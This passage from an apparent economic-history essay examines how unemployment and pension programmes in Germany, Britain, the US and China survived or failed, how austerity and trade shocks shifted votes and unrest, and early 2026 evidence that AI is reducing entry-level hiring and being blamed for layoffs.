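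On 27 March Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party offered a compromise. Contributions would stay at 3.5 percent, and the state would give the fund 150 million RM for 1930. If the money ran out, the state would lend more, but the government would then have to propose savings, higher contributions or new revenue. The People's Party accepted by a majority of nine votes. Three of the four Social Democratic ministers were also willing to accept, but their party's members of parliament, more than a third of them trade union leaders, rejected the compromise almost unanimously. The cabinet, the last of the republic to rest on a parliamentary majority, resigned that evening.

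Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der grossen Koalition im März 1930*, asks why the parties would risk parliamentary government over half a percent of wages. One reason is that unemployment benefit stops desperate people from undercutting wages, so unions and employers both saw the fund as part of their struggle over pay. The unions also did not want to postpone the decision because they expected rising unemployment to weaken them within a few months. Rudolf Hilferding, a former Social Democratic finance minister, thought leaving the government was a mistake, because the party could still have vetoed benefit cuts from inside it.

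Hilferding was probably right. Brüning became chancellor, and by October he had raised contributions to 6.5 percent and cut benefits. But the coalition also broke up for other reasons. The parties had lost their main common purpose two weeks earlier, when parliament approved the Young Plan for paying war reparations, and newspapers were naming Brüning as the next chancellor before the vote. Adamy and Steffen regard the dispute as the trigger for the break, not its underlying cause. Still, a fund that needed a new political bargain whenever unemployment rose was bound to strain any coalition of unions and employers.

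### Britain's fund and the crisis of 1931

Britain had set up an unemployment insurance scheme in 1911. *Who were the Unemployed?* (Whiteside, 2015) describes it as the first compulsory national one. It covered about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building and shipbuilding. The worker and the employer each paid 2½d a week, and the state added about 1⅔d. Benefit was 7s a week for up to 15 weeks a year. At these rates, the fund would break even with about 7 percent of its members drawing benefit.

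In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to 12 million of the country's 19 million workers, according to the Scottish Unemployed Workers' Network's *History of Unemployment*. The following year about 17 percent of insured workers were unemployed, and the rate stayed near or above 10 percent for the rest of the interwar period.

From 1918 the state had also raised expectations by paying former soldiers and many civilians a free "donation" while they were out of work. EBSCO's *Great Britain Establishes Unemployment Benefits* puts the cost at £62 million and notes that unemployed people preferred these payments to insurance because they were more generous. Ministers who feared unrest did not want to send the same people to the Poor Law once their insurance ran out, so from 1921 the fund paid extra weeks of benefit that their contributions did not cover. *Unemployment Insurance*, a 1928 newspaper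 article, reported an estimate that about half of unemployed workers had drawn benefit for more than 15 weeks in a year. By then many people called all unemployment benefit "the dole", whether or not the recipient had contributed.

Officials kept expecting unemployment to return to normal. In 1927 the government's advisers based the insurance fund's finances on an unemployment rate of 6 percent, but unemployment never fell that low between the wars. The fund borrowed more and more from the Treasury. In August 1931, during a run on the pound, the Labour cabinet split over a 10 percent cut in benefit, with nine of its twenty members opposed, and the government resigned. The National Government that followed made the cut and imposed a household means test on people who had used up their insurance.

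Parliament rebuilt the system in 1934 by moving the long-term unemployed to the tax-funded Unemployment Assistance Board and setting up a committee under William Beveridge to recommend changes to contributions and benefits before debts built up again. The Social Security Administration reports strong feeling among US planners against mixing insurance with relief, as Britain had done after 1920. They planned unemployment insurance as a first line of defence that would pay benefits for a limited number of weeks, with federal relief behind it.

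Within seventeen months, labour-led governments in Germany and Britain both fell over shortfalls in their unemployment funds. British politicians could form a new government with a large parliamentary majority, but German politicians could not. The fate of each political system therefore depended on much more than the design of its unemployment fund.

### Why sickness and pension insurance had an easier time

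In a slump, sickness insurance loses contributions, but its members don't all fall ill at once. In Germany, contributions fell by 31.3 percent between 1929 and 1931, according to DIW, an economic research institute. Spending fell too, partly because sick pay followed wages and partly because the government restricted benefits. The sickness funds ended 1931 with a deficit of only about 10 million Reichsmarks on spending of 1.6 billion.

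The hyperinflation of 1923 was more dangerous. Pension insurance for manual workers held assets of 2.1 billion marks in 1913, and Timm writes that by the end of the inflation the insurance institutions had lost their assets and were close to collapse. They recovered because current contributions could pay for current benefits once the currency was stable. Families who had lost their own savings had no similar way to recover. The institutions went through the same loss and recovery after 1945, because they had lent much of their money to a state that no longer existed.

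Giving workers a part in running the funds also created defenders of the system. *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (Steinmetz, 1991) reports that by 1914 Social Democrats, whose party had opposed Bismarck's laws, held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and job exchanges. Hundreds of workers also visited poor families on behalf of their town, traditionally a middle-class role. Parliament took the same approach to unemployment insurance in 1927, with what *The German Unemployment Insurance Act of 1927* (Wunderlich, 1928) calls "self-government" in its lower offices.

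The insurance survived without elected boards, though. The Nazis dismissed socialist officials and replaced the boards with appointed heads, but they kept the programmes. Barber notes that they also took farm workers and female domestic servants out of unemployment insurance. A dictatorship has its own reason to keep a pension scheme, since contributions come in years before many of the pensions are due. West Germany restored elected boards in the early 1950s and tied pensions to wages in 1957.

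Reunification extended West Germany's system, including unemployment insurance, to the east. By 1995 workers and employers were paying a combined 6.5 percent of wages for the insurance, according to Country Studies' *Unemployment Insurance*. This was the same rate as in October 1930. The Bundesbank's *The evolution of labour market-related government expenditure in Germany* (2015) reports that strong employment later allowed a cut to 3 percent, the original 1927 rate.

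### Programmes that create their own defenders

*Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, gives a more general explanation for why programmes last. Pierson asks why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social spending less than they had hoped. His answer relies on policy feedback, the idea that a programme changes the politics around it once it is running. Cutting a pension takes a visible sum from people who have planned around the money, while each taxpayer gains too little to notice. The people who lose will probably remember the cut at the next election.

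Franklin Roosevelt chose to pay for US Social Security through a payroll tax to make the programme hard to abolish. With those taxes in place, he said in 1941, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". In 1981 Reagan proposed cutting pensions for early retirees, and the Senate passed a resolution against it by 96 votes to 0.

Britain's earnings-related state pension had far fewer defenders. It started only in 1978, so almost nobody had retired on it when Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986. Older pension schemes are also harder to replace for financial reasons. Once workers' contributions are paying for current pensioners, replacing the scheme with private savings means one generation must pay for both its parents' pensions and its own.

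Andrea Campbell found direct evidence of feedback in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). Americans with higher incomes usually participate more in politics, but when the issue was Social Security, poorer pensioners were more active than richer ones because they depended on it more. This kind of feedback requires beneficiaries who can vote, and few labourers on poor relief could vote in 1834.

Social Security, created in 1935, was also fragile at first. Congress left its benefits unchanged from 1940 to 1950, and during those years more old people received means-tested assistance than insurance pensions. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by about 77 percent and brought in millions more workers. Without that decision, the programme might have become a minor supplement to assistance.

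It also had time to adjust. Pensions follow the same formula as unemployment benefit, with pensioners in place of claimants, but the number of pensioners changes slowly and predictably. The United States had about five contributors for each beneficiary in 1960 and 3.4 in 1990, and over those thirty years Congress raised the combined contribution from 6 to 12.4 percent. The German unemployment fund had to raise its contribution from 3 to 6.5 percent in ten months.

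### Targeted and universal benefits

If programmes last because voters defend them, programmes that help only the poor may do less for the poor than programmes that also benefit the middle class. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made this argument in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). They compared rich countries using income data from the 1980s and found less poverty and inequality where insurance covered nearly everyone and also replaced part of middle-class earnings. They argued that middle-class voters will pay for a much larger programme if they benefit from it too.

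Equal payments require a much higher tax than targeted payments to help the poor by the same amount. Suppose a country's total income is 100, of which the poorest fifth earn 5, and the government taxes everyone's income at 4 percent. If the poorest fifth get all of the money, they receive 4, pay 0.2 and gain 3.8. If the government divides it equally, they receive 0.8, pay 0.2 and gain only 0.6. To match the gain of 3.8 with equal payments, the tax would have to be about 25 percent, more than six times as high. Korpi and Palme's argument depends on voters accepting a difference that large.

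Later researchers have found less support for the paradox. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013) repeated the analysis with newer data and more countries and found that heavier targeting was no longer associated with less redistribution. David Brady and Amie Bostic (2015) found that countries with more universal benefits did have larger programmes and less poverty, as Korpi and Palme would expect. Targeting by itself was associated with weaker public support for redistribution, which could still matter in the long run, but not with smaller programmes or more poverty. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël (2018) defended the original claim after measuring universalism by how programmes work instead of by who receives the money.

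Much of the disagreement is about measurement. A universal pension can look targeted in income data because pensioners have low incomes, and there are too few rich countries to separate the effects of benefit design from everything else about Denmark or the United States. Pierson also found that means-tested programmes did not consistently do worse than universal ones under Reagan and Thatcher. I therefore think the paradox plausibly explains how the Nordic countries built large welfare states, but it is a weak basis for predicting that a targeted programme will shrink.

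### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Limiting help to people who lost their jobs for a particular reason raises different problems. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to win votes for lower tariffs. It offered retraining and longer income support to American workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Workers had to apply as a group and prove that imports were responsible, and the rules were so strict that no group succeeded until 1969. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974. By 1980 the programme was helping about 530,000 people, many of them laid-off car workers, at a cost of $1.6 billion. Congress cut it sharply in 1981.

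Trade Adjustment Assistance did very little during the largest recent trade shock. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local areas more and less exposed to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Where imports rose by $1,000 per worker, government transfers rose by about $58 per person. The programme accounted for about 23 cents of that, and disability insurance for more than $8. Most of the response was passive, through existing programmes.

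Evidence on whether the programme helped the people it reached is mixed. An evaluation for the Department of Labor by Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance, and found that participants were still earning less four years later. But people who enrolled may have had worse prospects to begin with. Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided this problem by comparing groups of workers whose cases went to more and less lenient government investigators, since which investigator a group got was close to random. He found that workers whose groups won approval earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though their yearly advantage had faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, and if he is right, the programme worked fairly well for the few people it reached.

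Members of Congress negotiating over trade did the most to keep the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme going. In June 2015 many House Democrats who supported the programme voted against renewing it in order to block a trade bill that depended on the renewal. Congress renewed it later that month. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the president did not need it to pass a trade agreement.

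### What the survivors have in common

Contributions alone do not explain which programmes last. The British and German unemployment funds both had contributors with a legal right to benefits, and both went through severe cuts. The Old Poor Law had no such contributors and lasted 233 years, funded by a local property tax.

The programmes that ran most smoothly insured risks whose cost changes slowly, covered enough voters to make cuts politically dangerous, and had existed long enough for people to rely on them. They could also adjust before a crisis, for example through pensions that follow wages or prices automatically. Unemployment insurance lasted in Germany and Britain only after governments had separated the long-term unemployed from the fund. Trade Adjustment Assistance had few recipients, no dedicated funding and a regular need for renewal, so it was the easiest to end. Five programmes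 are too few to show which of these features matters most, particularly since Social Security has nearly all of them.

These records are also a selected sample, because historians write more about programmes that lasted or collapsed dramatically. In 1910 France required workers and peasants to contribute to pensions, but most of the people the scheme was meant to cover never paid in, and parliament replaced it around 1930. In 1988 the US Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to protect against very large medical bills, and charged pensioners for it. Better-off pensioners objected to paying the most, and Congress repealed the expansion the next year. Both schemes had contributions and a broad membership, so counting only the programmes that survived would make those features look more protective than they are.

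A programme can also last without doing much for the people who need it. By early 1933 the German unemployment fund was solvent and had recently produced a surplus of almost 400 million RM. But Adamy and Steffen report that only 11 percent of the unemployed were still drawing its benefit, and that the average benefit was 46 percent lower than in 1927. Benefits can shrink slowly too. Thatcher's government tied Britain's basic state pension to prices instead of earnings in 1980. No government abolished the pension, but over the next two decades it fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth.

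## Political effects of expanding or cutting support since 1930

Heinrich Brüning's government cut German unemployment benefit to keep the fund solvent, and in July 1932, two months after he lost office, the Nazi Party became the largest in the Reichstag. The timing alone is weak evidence that the cuts helped the Nazis, because the Depression was deepening in the same years. Economists have since compared countries, districts and individuals to find out how withdrawing or extending support affects politics. Most of their evidence is about elections. Most of the people who lost work or benefits in these cases could vote, unlike the Swing rioters.

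### Budget cuts and unrest

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in each of 24 European countries, year by year, between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged just under 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 in years with cuts of 5 percent or more.

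After allowing for economic growth, population, type of regime and permanent differences between countries, they found that a spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people a year, an increase of about a fifth over the average of 0.72. Tax rises made no clear difference. Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, riots and strikes.

A slump can cause both cuts and unrest. To isolate the effect of cuts, Ponticelli and Voth use neighbouring countries' spending decisions from the year before as an instrumental variable, assuming that finance ministers copy their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the mood at home. They include only neighbours that had been calm, so that protest spreading across borders doesn't distort the result. By this method, the same cut leads to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the simple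 estimate.

Ponticelli and Voth suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make cuts look less provocative than they are. This is reasonable, but it is hard to believe it explains a tenfold gap between the two estimates. The larger estimate, an extra 1.7 incidents, is more than twice the average from all causes. It also relies on neighbours' decisions, which predict a country's own spending only moderately well, and neighbouring countries share wars and political trends as well as slumps. The smaller estimate is a safer guide. Ponticelli and Voth measure all central government spending, including the army, so neither estimate directly tests the effect of cutting support for the poor.

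People often protested before they had lost anything. In Italy, protests against pension and benefit cuts planned for 1995 peaked in October and November 1994. In France, protests followed within weeks of Prime Minister Alain Juppé presenting his plan in November 1995.

The link between cuts and unrest is clear only in full democracies. In less democratic countries it was small and uncertain, perhaps because police prevented protests or newspapers did not report them. An earlier version of the study, Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy*, described the responses of autocracies and democracies as broadly similar. The published comparison includes only 267 yearly observations from less democratic countries, so it can't rule out an effect there.

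Alberto Alesina and colleagues have found that governments do not usually lose votes after cutting their deficits. But cuts can also help parties that want to replace the political system, so a government's own vote is an incomplete measure of the political effects.

### Brüning's cuts and the Nazi vote

Brüning governed largely by emergency decree. Between July 1930 and December 1931, his decrees raised nearly all the main national taxes, cut civil servants' pay and excluded many people from benefits. Between 1930 and 1932, real spending fell by 14 percent at the national level and by 8 percent in the states. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 18.3 percent in September 1930 to 37.3 percent in July 1932.

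*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compares changes in spending by 98 cities with changes in the Nazi vote over four elections from 1930 to 1933. It controls for unemployment and for house-building, as a measure of the local economy. Where a city's spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi vote share was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest association with the Nazi vote.

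The study also used tax records for 1,024 districts. A rise of one standard deviation in the income tax rate was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations higher, depending on the elections compared. Taxes on wages made no difference in the 1932 elections. The evidence on spending is therefore stronger than the evidence on taxes.

Cities might have cut spending because their economies were collapsing, and the collapse could then explain the Nazi gains. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the cuts using the share of each city's budget that came from the national government in 1929. Brüning cut these transfers everywhere, so the cities that depended on them most lost the most, whatever their politics. This method gave a somewhat larger effect than the simple comparison. Cities that depended on transfers may have been vulnerable in other ways,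 but their dependence was unrelated to religion, unemployment or house-building. Neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which probably had similar economies but different budgets, showed the same pattern.

These comparisons can't show how much of the national rise came from austerity. The Nazi share of the vote had already risen from under 3 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in September 1930, two months after the first decree. Anger at the announcement may have contributed, but most of the cuts had not yet taken effect.

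Unemployed workers, who lost the most, turned more to the Communists, while the Nazis did better among slightly better-off people who still had something to lose. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues suggest that worsening health helps explain the Nazi vote. In 51 larger cities, deaths rose more where health spending fell more, and allowing for deaths shrinks the link between health spending and the Nazi vote by about a third. This is suggestive, but the link was weak in this smaller group of cities even before allowing for deaths.

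Days after the last decree imposing cuts, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that it would help his party to victory. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to ease the cuts in the second half of 1932, and the Nazi vote share fell to 33.1 percent that November. The economy was also improving by then, so the fall alone is weak evidence that easing the cuts reduced Nazi support.

Cuts alone did not bring the Nazis to power, and countries such as Britain cut benefits in the same years and remained democracies. The German case shows that political conflict over cuts can take place through elections and still destroy democracy.

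### British austerity and the Brexit referendum

The coalition government that took office in Britain in 2010 cut real spending on welfare and social protection by about 16 percent per person, while protecting pensions. In June 2016, 52 percent of voters chose to leave the European Union. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2018) argues that the cuts may have decided the result.

Fetzer used estimates of how much each district's working-age adults would lose from the changes to benefits. The loss averaged £447 a year and ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town. He compared support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, before and after the cuts in districts that stood to lose more and districts that stood to lose less. The average loss raised UKIP's share by 3.6 percentage points in the 2014 European election and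 by 11.6 points in the 2015 local elections. From the local results, Fetzer calculated that the Leave vote could have been up to 9.5 points lower without austerity. A shift of about 2 points from Leave to Remain would have reversed the result.

His second design followed the same people over time, using a survey of about 40,000 households. It covered three cuts:

- **Council tax:** the government stopped funding a rebate on this local tax for people on low incomes.
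- **Disability:** claimants had to pass a tougher assessment.
- **Housing:** social tenants with a spare room lost part of their housing benefit, a measure critics called the "bedroom tax".

Support for UKIP rose by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points among the people affected, while average support across the survey was 4.7 percent. The people affected were also about 7 points more likely to support Leave than people in the same district with similar qualifications, ages and incomes.

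Lost income was not the only reason benefit cuts increased support for UKIP. People who lost the council tax rebate fell behind with their payments. But most long-term disability claimants should have received about as much as before, and Fetzer found no sign that they were worse off. They still became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials did not care about people like them.

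The survey is better evidence than the district comparison, but it supports a much smaller effect on the referendum. The three cuts affected about 10 percent of households. Even if they caused the whole 7-point difference in support for Leave, they would have added only about 0.7 points to the national vote. Any larger effect would have to come from other cuts, such as those to tax credits, and from damage to local economies. Fetzer finds that each pound cut from benefits reduced local output by about £2.50, so some wider effect is likely.

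Critics have focused on the larger figure. The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, by two doctoral students, objects that support for UKIP is not the same as support for Leave, and that the 10-point estimate comes from local elections. Fetzer (2019) replies in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* that UKIP's vote is the best available measure over time, and attributes 6 to 11 points of the Leave vote to austerity. The European election still implies an effect about a third as large as the local elections do.

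The political scientist Robert Ford pointed out that UKIP did best in 2014 among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer replied that about half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had gone too far, and only about 6 percent wanted them to go much further. UKIP voters disliked austerity, but slightly less than other voters did. Fetzer's reply answers Ford's point reasonably well, since a party can gain protest votes from people who disagree with its other supporters.

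*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) is worded more cautiously than its working paper, which called UKIP's rise "causally associated" with austerity. The published abstract refers to a "significant association". A statistics blog post with the same title describes the argument as fairly convincing but notes that the places hit hardest by the cuts might have moved to the right anyway. Fetzer found no sign of this before the cuts began, but UKIP often had no local candidates in those years, so a trend towards it would have been hard to see.

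Fetzer also links the cuts to displacement, arguing that they turned long-standing economic grievances into votes. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig had found that the Leave vote was higher in areas that had faced more competition from Chinese imports. Those areas had been losing manufacturing jobs since well before 2010. UKIP had been campaigning since the 1990s, but its support there grew quickly only after 2010. Until then, benefits had partly offset the losses of people with few qualifications in the labour market.

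### Import competition in the United States

American workers faced the same competition with less help to begin with. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced yearly household earnings by about $549 per working-age adult. That comes to about $370 per resident, since roughly two-thirds of residents are of working age. Government transfers rose by $58 per resident, which replaced about a sixth of the lost earnings, and almost none of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

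In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared elections from 2000 to 2016 in areas more and less exposed to Chinese imports. Because American demand also affects imports, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries as an instrumental variable.

Areas more exposed to Chinese import competition became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, watched more Fox News and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Exposure helped conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and liberal Democrats in areas where most residents belonged to minorities, while moderate Democrats lost in both. In a separate note, Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, the Democrats would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and therefore the presidency.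 Fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, so almost any modest influence could have changed the result.

The main objection is that manufacturing areas differ from others in race, education and religion, and might have moved to the right even without Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues control for many of these differences and describe their evidence as strong but not definitive. The direction of the effect also changed over time. Yi Che and colleagues found that counties more exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats in the 2000s, when Democrats were more likely to oppose trade deals. Voters in places that lost jobs seem to have moved towards whichever party promised to fight the trade competition behind the losses.

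Yotam Margalit (2011) provides some evidence that help would have softened the reaction. He found that between 2000 and 2004, President George W. Bush lost more support where foreign competition had cost jobs, but the loss was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Areas with more approvals may have had better-organised unions or more active state officials, so the assistance itself may not explain the smaller loss.

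The political reaction in Britain was easier to trace than the one in America. A benefit cut has a date and a responsible minister, and the people who lose money know what they had before. Someone who received no help after their factory closed could blame several culprits, and may never have expected anything from the government. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

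But part of the difference is that researchers can measure the effects of withdrawing a benefit more easily than the effects of never offering one. They can compare the same people before and after a withdrawal, but where a benefit never existed, they can only make comparisons with places that also differ in many other ways. So the effect of withdrawal is often clearer, but not necessarily larger. Since American transfers replaced only a sixth of lost earnings, the absence of help may well have mattered more in total than any single cut.

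### New Deal spending and loyalty

Governments that expand support have also tended to benefit politically. Starting in 1933, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal expanded the federal government's role in relief, public works and farm support on an unprecedented scale. Shawn Kantor, Price Fishback and John Wallis (2013) compared changes in the Democratic presidential vote across counties that received different amounts of federal spending. They estimated that going from no relief and public works spending to the average of $277 per person raised the long-run Democratic share by 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

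Gavin Wright showed in 1974 that New Deal money went disproportionately to states where it could win the most electoral votes. If money went to people already likely to vote Democratic, the spending would appear to have won more votes than it did. Kantor and colleagues used instrumental variables to address this problem. Their estimate of the spending's effect on votes is still small compared with Roosevelt's majorities, which came mainly from the Depression.

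In *New Deal, New Patriots* (2023), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that counties that had received more New Deal money bought more war bonds, sent more volunteers and won more medals for bravery during the Second World War. The same counties had not stood out for volunteering in the First World War, so they had not simply always been more patriotic. Caprettini and Voth found a similar pattern for individuals when they matched soldiers to the 1940 census.

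To separate cause from correlation, Caprettini and Voth used droughts and seats on congressional committees, both of which brought counties more farm support. Drought is a questionable instrument because it also made farmers poorer, and poor young men had more reason to join the army for the pay. Poverty is a less likely explanation for bond purchases and medals, and committee seats don't have this problem. Together, the results are good evidence that people who had received help were more willing to do something for their country in return.

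Strikes increased in the United States even as the New Deal expanded relief. About 324,000 American workers went on strike in 1932, about 1.5 million in 1934 and nearly 1.9 million in 1937. Federal relief officials had ruled in 1933 that strikers' families could receive relief if they needed it, unless the Labor Department found the strike unjustified, so relief may have helped some workers stay out longer. New laws protecting unions were probably more important, but the strike totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

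Relief probably reduced crime. Ryan Johnson, Kantor and Fishback studied 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and found that a 10 percent increase in relief went with about 1 percent less property crime. Their instrumental-variable estimates put the reduction at 5.6 to 10 percent. As with the European protests, the size of the effect is uncertain because the methods give such different estimates. Hungry people may have stolen less once they had relief, while workers with enough to live on were more willing to strike for more.

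Dictatorships can win support with public works too. Nico Voigtländer and Voth found that opposition to the Nazis at the polls fell faster between November 1933 and August 1934 where the government was building motorways. Votes in a police state are a poor guide to opinion, but the police were active everywhere, so their presence alone doesn't explain the faster fall in those areas.

### Layoffs and dibao in China

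In the late 1990s, China's government restructured or closed thousands of state-owned firms, which laid off roughly 30 million workers within a few years. The firms had provided housing, health care and pensions as well as wages. Re-employment centres were supposed to pay laid-off workers a living allowance for up to three years, but many firms could not afford their share of the cost. The workers could not vote the government out, and independent unions were illegal.

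Many of them protested. In March 2002 tens of thousands of workers marched in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang over unpaid wages, unpaid pensions and corrupt managers. The authorities paid some of what the workers were owed and arrested the organisers. A court sentenced one organiser, Yao Fuxin, to seven years in prison and another, Xiao Yunliang, to four.

The central government also expanded the minimum living guarantee, or dibao, a means-tested benefit that tops up a household's income to a locally set minimum, much as the Berkshire scale did. The government had made dibao a national programme for cities in 1999, and the number of recipients rose from about 4 million in 2000 to more than 20 million at the end of 2002. The protests stayed local and the Communist Party remained in control. Nobody can say how much dibao contributed to this, because the police were also suppressing protest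 and a fast-growing economy was creating jobs.

Later evidence also suggests that Chinese officials respond to unrest with both money and force. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li found that when Chinese exports fell between 2013 and 2015, strikes increased more in the areas that lost more exports, and local governments there spent more on public security and social programmes.

Officials also seem to pay attention to threats when they handle individual requests. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) posted requests for help getting dibao on the websites of 2,103 county governments. About a third replied. Requests that mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to higher officials were about 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to get a reply. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no clear difference.

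In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Pan argues that local officials went further and turned dibao into a means of surveillance. They gave it to people on official lists of potential troublemakers, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners, whether or not they were the poorest. Recipients got regular home visits, household checks and offers of work, which let officials track where they were and what they were doing.

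Pan found that this use of dibao damaged people's view of the government's competence and legitimacy, and could set off protests among those who had been refused. Poor families who received no money could see it going to neighbours with a record of causing trouble. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that concessions can encourage more unrest, although here the resentment came mainly from people who had made no threat. Pan's evidence is observational, and neighbourhoods with many people on the lists may already have been more restless. Censorship also hides many protests, so the size of the backlash is much less certain than the fact that officials used dibao in this way.

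## What AI has done to jobs and politics so far

By the end of 2026, AI had not visibly displaced American workers on the scale that Chinese import competition once did. The clearest change is that people starting their careers are finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

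*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could greatly speed up. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100).

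The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers. It doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs; in fact, they left or lost jobs less often than before.

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that had expanded on cheap credit cut back on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for differences between occupations, including their sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in the most exposed fifth.

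| Allowing for | Gap at firms followed since 2018 | Gap at firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Controlling for education cuts the gap by half or more, and the remaining estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. AI may be best at the formal knowledge people learn in college, so comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates could remove part of AI's real effect. But demand for young graduates could also have weakened for other reasons.

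Differences in how people use AI give some support to the AI explanation. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations by whether people hand over a task or work on it with Claude's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly worked with Claude. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Still, they call their findings descriptive, not causal. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms.

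Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier downturns. In government records from 21 states, employment in exposed industries fell by about 13 percent among people aged 22 to 24 between 2022 and the end of 2025, but rose slightly among people aged 35 to 44. After adjusting for changes in other industries, employment of the younger group fell by about 16 percent relative to the older group. The same calculation gives 15 percent for the 2001 recession and 18 percent for that of 2008–09, including their aftermaths, which came long before generative AI.

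This weakens the case against AI less than it seems to, because there has been no recession since 2022, and Meng and Chen found that the recent gap is unusually large for a period without a downturn. Exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier episodes, but recently they seem to have kept them. However, Meng and Chen can't rule out interest rates as a cause. The result also depends on the method. In a national household survey, the gap is 12 percent by one calculation and only 2 percent by another.

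Evidence from studies of individual firms is mixed. Meng and Chen cite American evidence that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring, but also evidence that firms using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. A Danish study found no early-career decline tied to AI adoption. In France, employers hired and dismissed fewer young people in jobs highly exposed to AI. Swedish researchers warn that rules protecting long-serving staff can make cutbacks fall on the young, whatever their cause. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but the size of the effect is not yet known.

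### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41 percent from the year before. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts (21 percent) to AI, according to a Chinese summary of the figures, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160 percent more than a year earlier. The monthly figures are erratic. In November employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October.

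Technology companies used to cite AI most often as a reason for job cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger's chief revenue officer, who says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it too. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, quotes an economist who says that insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row. In insurance, at least, the announcements match the fall in employment, though AI need not be the cause.

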